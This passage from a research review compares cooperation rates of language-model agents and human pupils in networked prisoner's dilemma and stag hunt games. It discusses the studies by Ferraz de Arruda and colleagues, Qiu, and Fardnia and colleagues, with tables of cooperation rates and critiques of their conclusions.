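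The table gives the share of rounds in which a player cooperated, averaged over players, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | Pupils | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven network, fixed | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

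Cooperation among the programs fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the pupils. With fixed neighbours, it was similar on the two networks. Reshuffling neighbours lowered cooperation on the lattice and raised it on the uneven network, so keeping neighbours fixed did not consistently increase cooperation.

The programs on the lattice differed from one another much less than the pupils did. If 625 identical players had each cooperated at random 29.1% of the time for 51 rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates would have been about 0.064, close to the programs' 0.069. For the pupils, chance would have produced 0.068, far below the actual 0.170. Unlike the pupils, the programs included almost no habitual cooperators or defectors.

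Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues interpret a similar comparison differently. They found that the pupils' distribution of individual cooperation was 0.085 away from that of purely random players and 0.081 away from that of the best lattice simulation. The simulation was therefore hardly better than random players at reproducing the variety among the pupils. They conclude that independent random choice largely explains this variety, but the two distances are not enough to show that.

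The programs also differed from the pupils in how they chose their actions from round to round. The pupils repeated their previous action 64% of the time. The programs did so 58% of the time, about as often as random players with the same average would. Unlike random players, the programs responded to their neighbours. But after cooperating, their probability of cooperating again typically differed from the pupils' by about 0.4, and after defecting, they reacted to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to the pupils.

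Replacing a fifth of the programs with players who chose at random made the fluctuations in cooperation more like the pupils', but the decision rules still did not match. Average cooperation was closest to the pupils' when 60% of the players chose at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulation can reproduce a group's total while its simulated players decide differently from people. Using such programs to predict how people would respond to a new rule or payoff would mean relying on the decision rules that did not match.

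Telling the programs in the prompt that their neighbours were human also substantially changed their behaviour, while describing them as students or giving them a gender made little difference.

### Model and prompt against network

Other studies allow a rough comparison of the network's effect with those of the model and the prompt. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) put 50 copies of a small Llama model on several networks, with about four neighbours each. Each copy had a personality type in its prompt and could cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against another. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperation rate over 20 rounds was 0.478 on the "regular" network, 0.456 and 0.367 on two small-world networks, which replace some links with random ones, and 0.420 on a scale-free network.

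Qiu attributes the regular network's lead to tight clustering, which keeps defection local, and says the small-world shortcuts spread it, but the networks' measurements do not fit this explanation. The regular network had a clustering coefficient of only 0.090, against 0.343 for the first small-world network, and a shorter average path between players. It was neither a square lattice nor a ring of near neighbours, which would have a coefficient of 0.5. The regular network led the small-world ones with three different random seeds, but its own rate varied from 0.478 to 0.646 between seeds, more than the networks differed with any single seed.

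The programs' choices hardly depended on the game either. Playing in pairs, they cooperated 49% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 53% in a stag hunt with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which stag is the better choice whenever more than a third of partners hunt it. On the networks, they chose stag 51% to 59% of the time in the stag hunt, again most often on the regular network. Players who copied or chose a best reply would normally have settled on one strategy, which would be stag if they started evenly split in a well-mixed population.

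In Qiu's simulations the network affected cooperation only through the prompt. When the prompt no longer reported how many neighbours had cooperated, cooperation on the regular network fell to 0.242 and the four networks became almost indistinguishable. In games between pairs, removing the history of play made little difference.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had eight programs play 16 rounds on a network. A cooperator paid $0.05 per neighbour, and each neighbour received $0.10. After each round, the programs could drop a neighbour or add a new one. The networks started as small-world, scale-free or random, and none was a lattice. The table compares the range of cooperation rates in the two studies.

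| Study | Between networks | Between models | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| Fardnia and colleagues | 0.66 to 0.76 | 0.28 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.93 |

In both studies, changing the model or rewording the prompt changed cooperation several times as much as changing the network. Qiu's figures for models come from the regular network, and those for prompts come from pairs with and without personality descriptions. The other study's range between models comes from mixed groups that started on the small-world network.

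Fardnia and colleagues' programs cooperated 65% of the time under neutral instructions and 93% when told to maximise society's wealth. They also cooperated 89% of the time when told to maximise their own wealth, which is odd because cooperating costs money in the round itself. The researchers also report that the random network dramatically improves cooperation, though one of the four models, Llama 3, cooperated less there. The number of neighbours could account for the difference between networks, because programs began with 2.5 neighbours on average on the random network and 6.25 on the small-world network.
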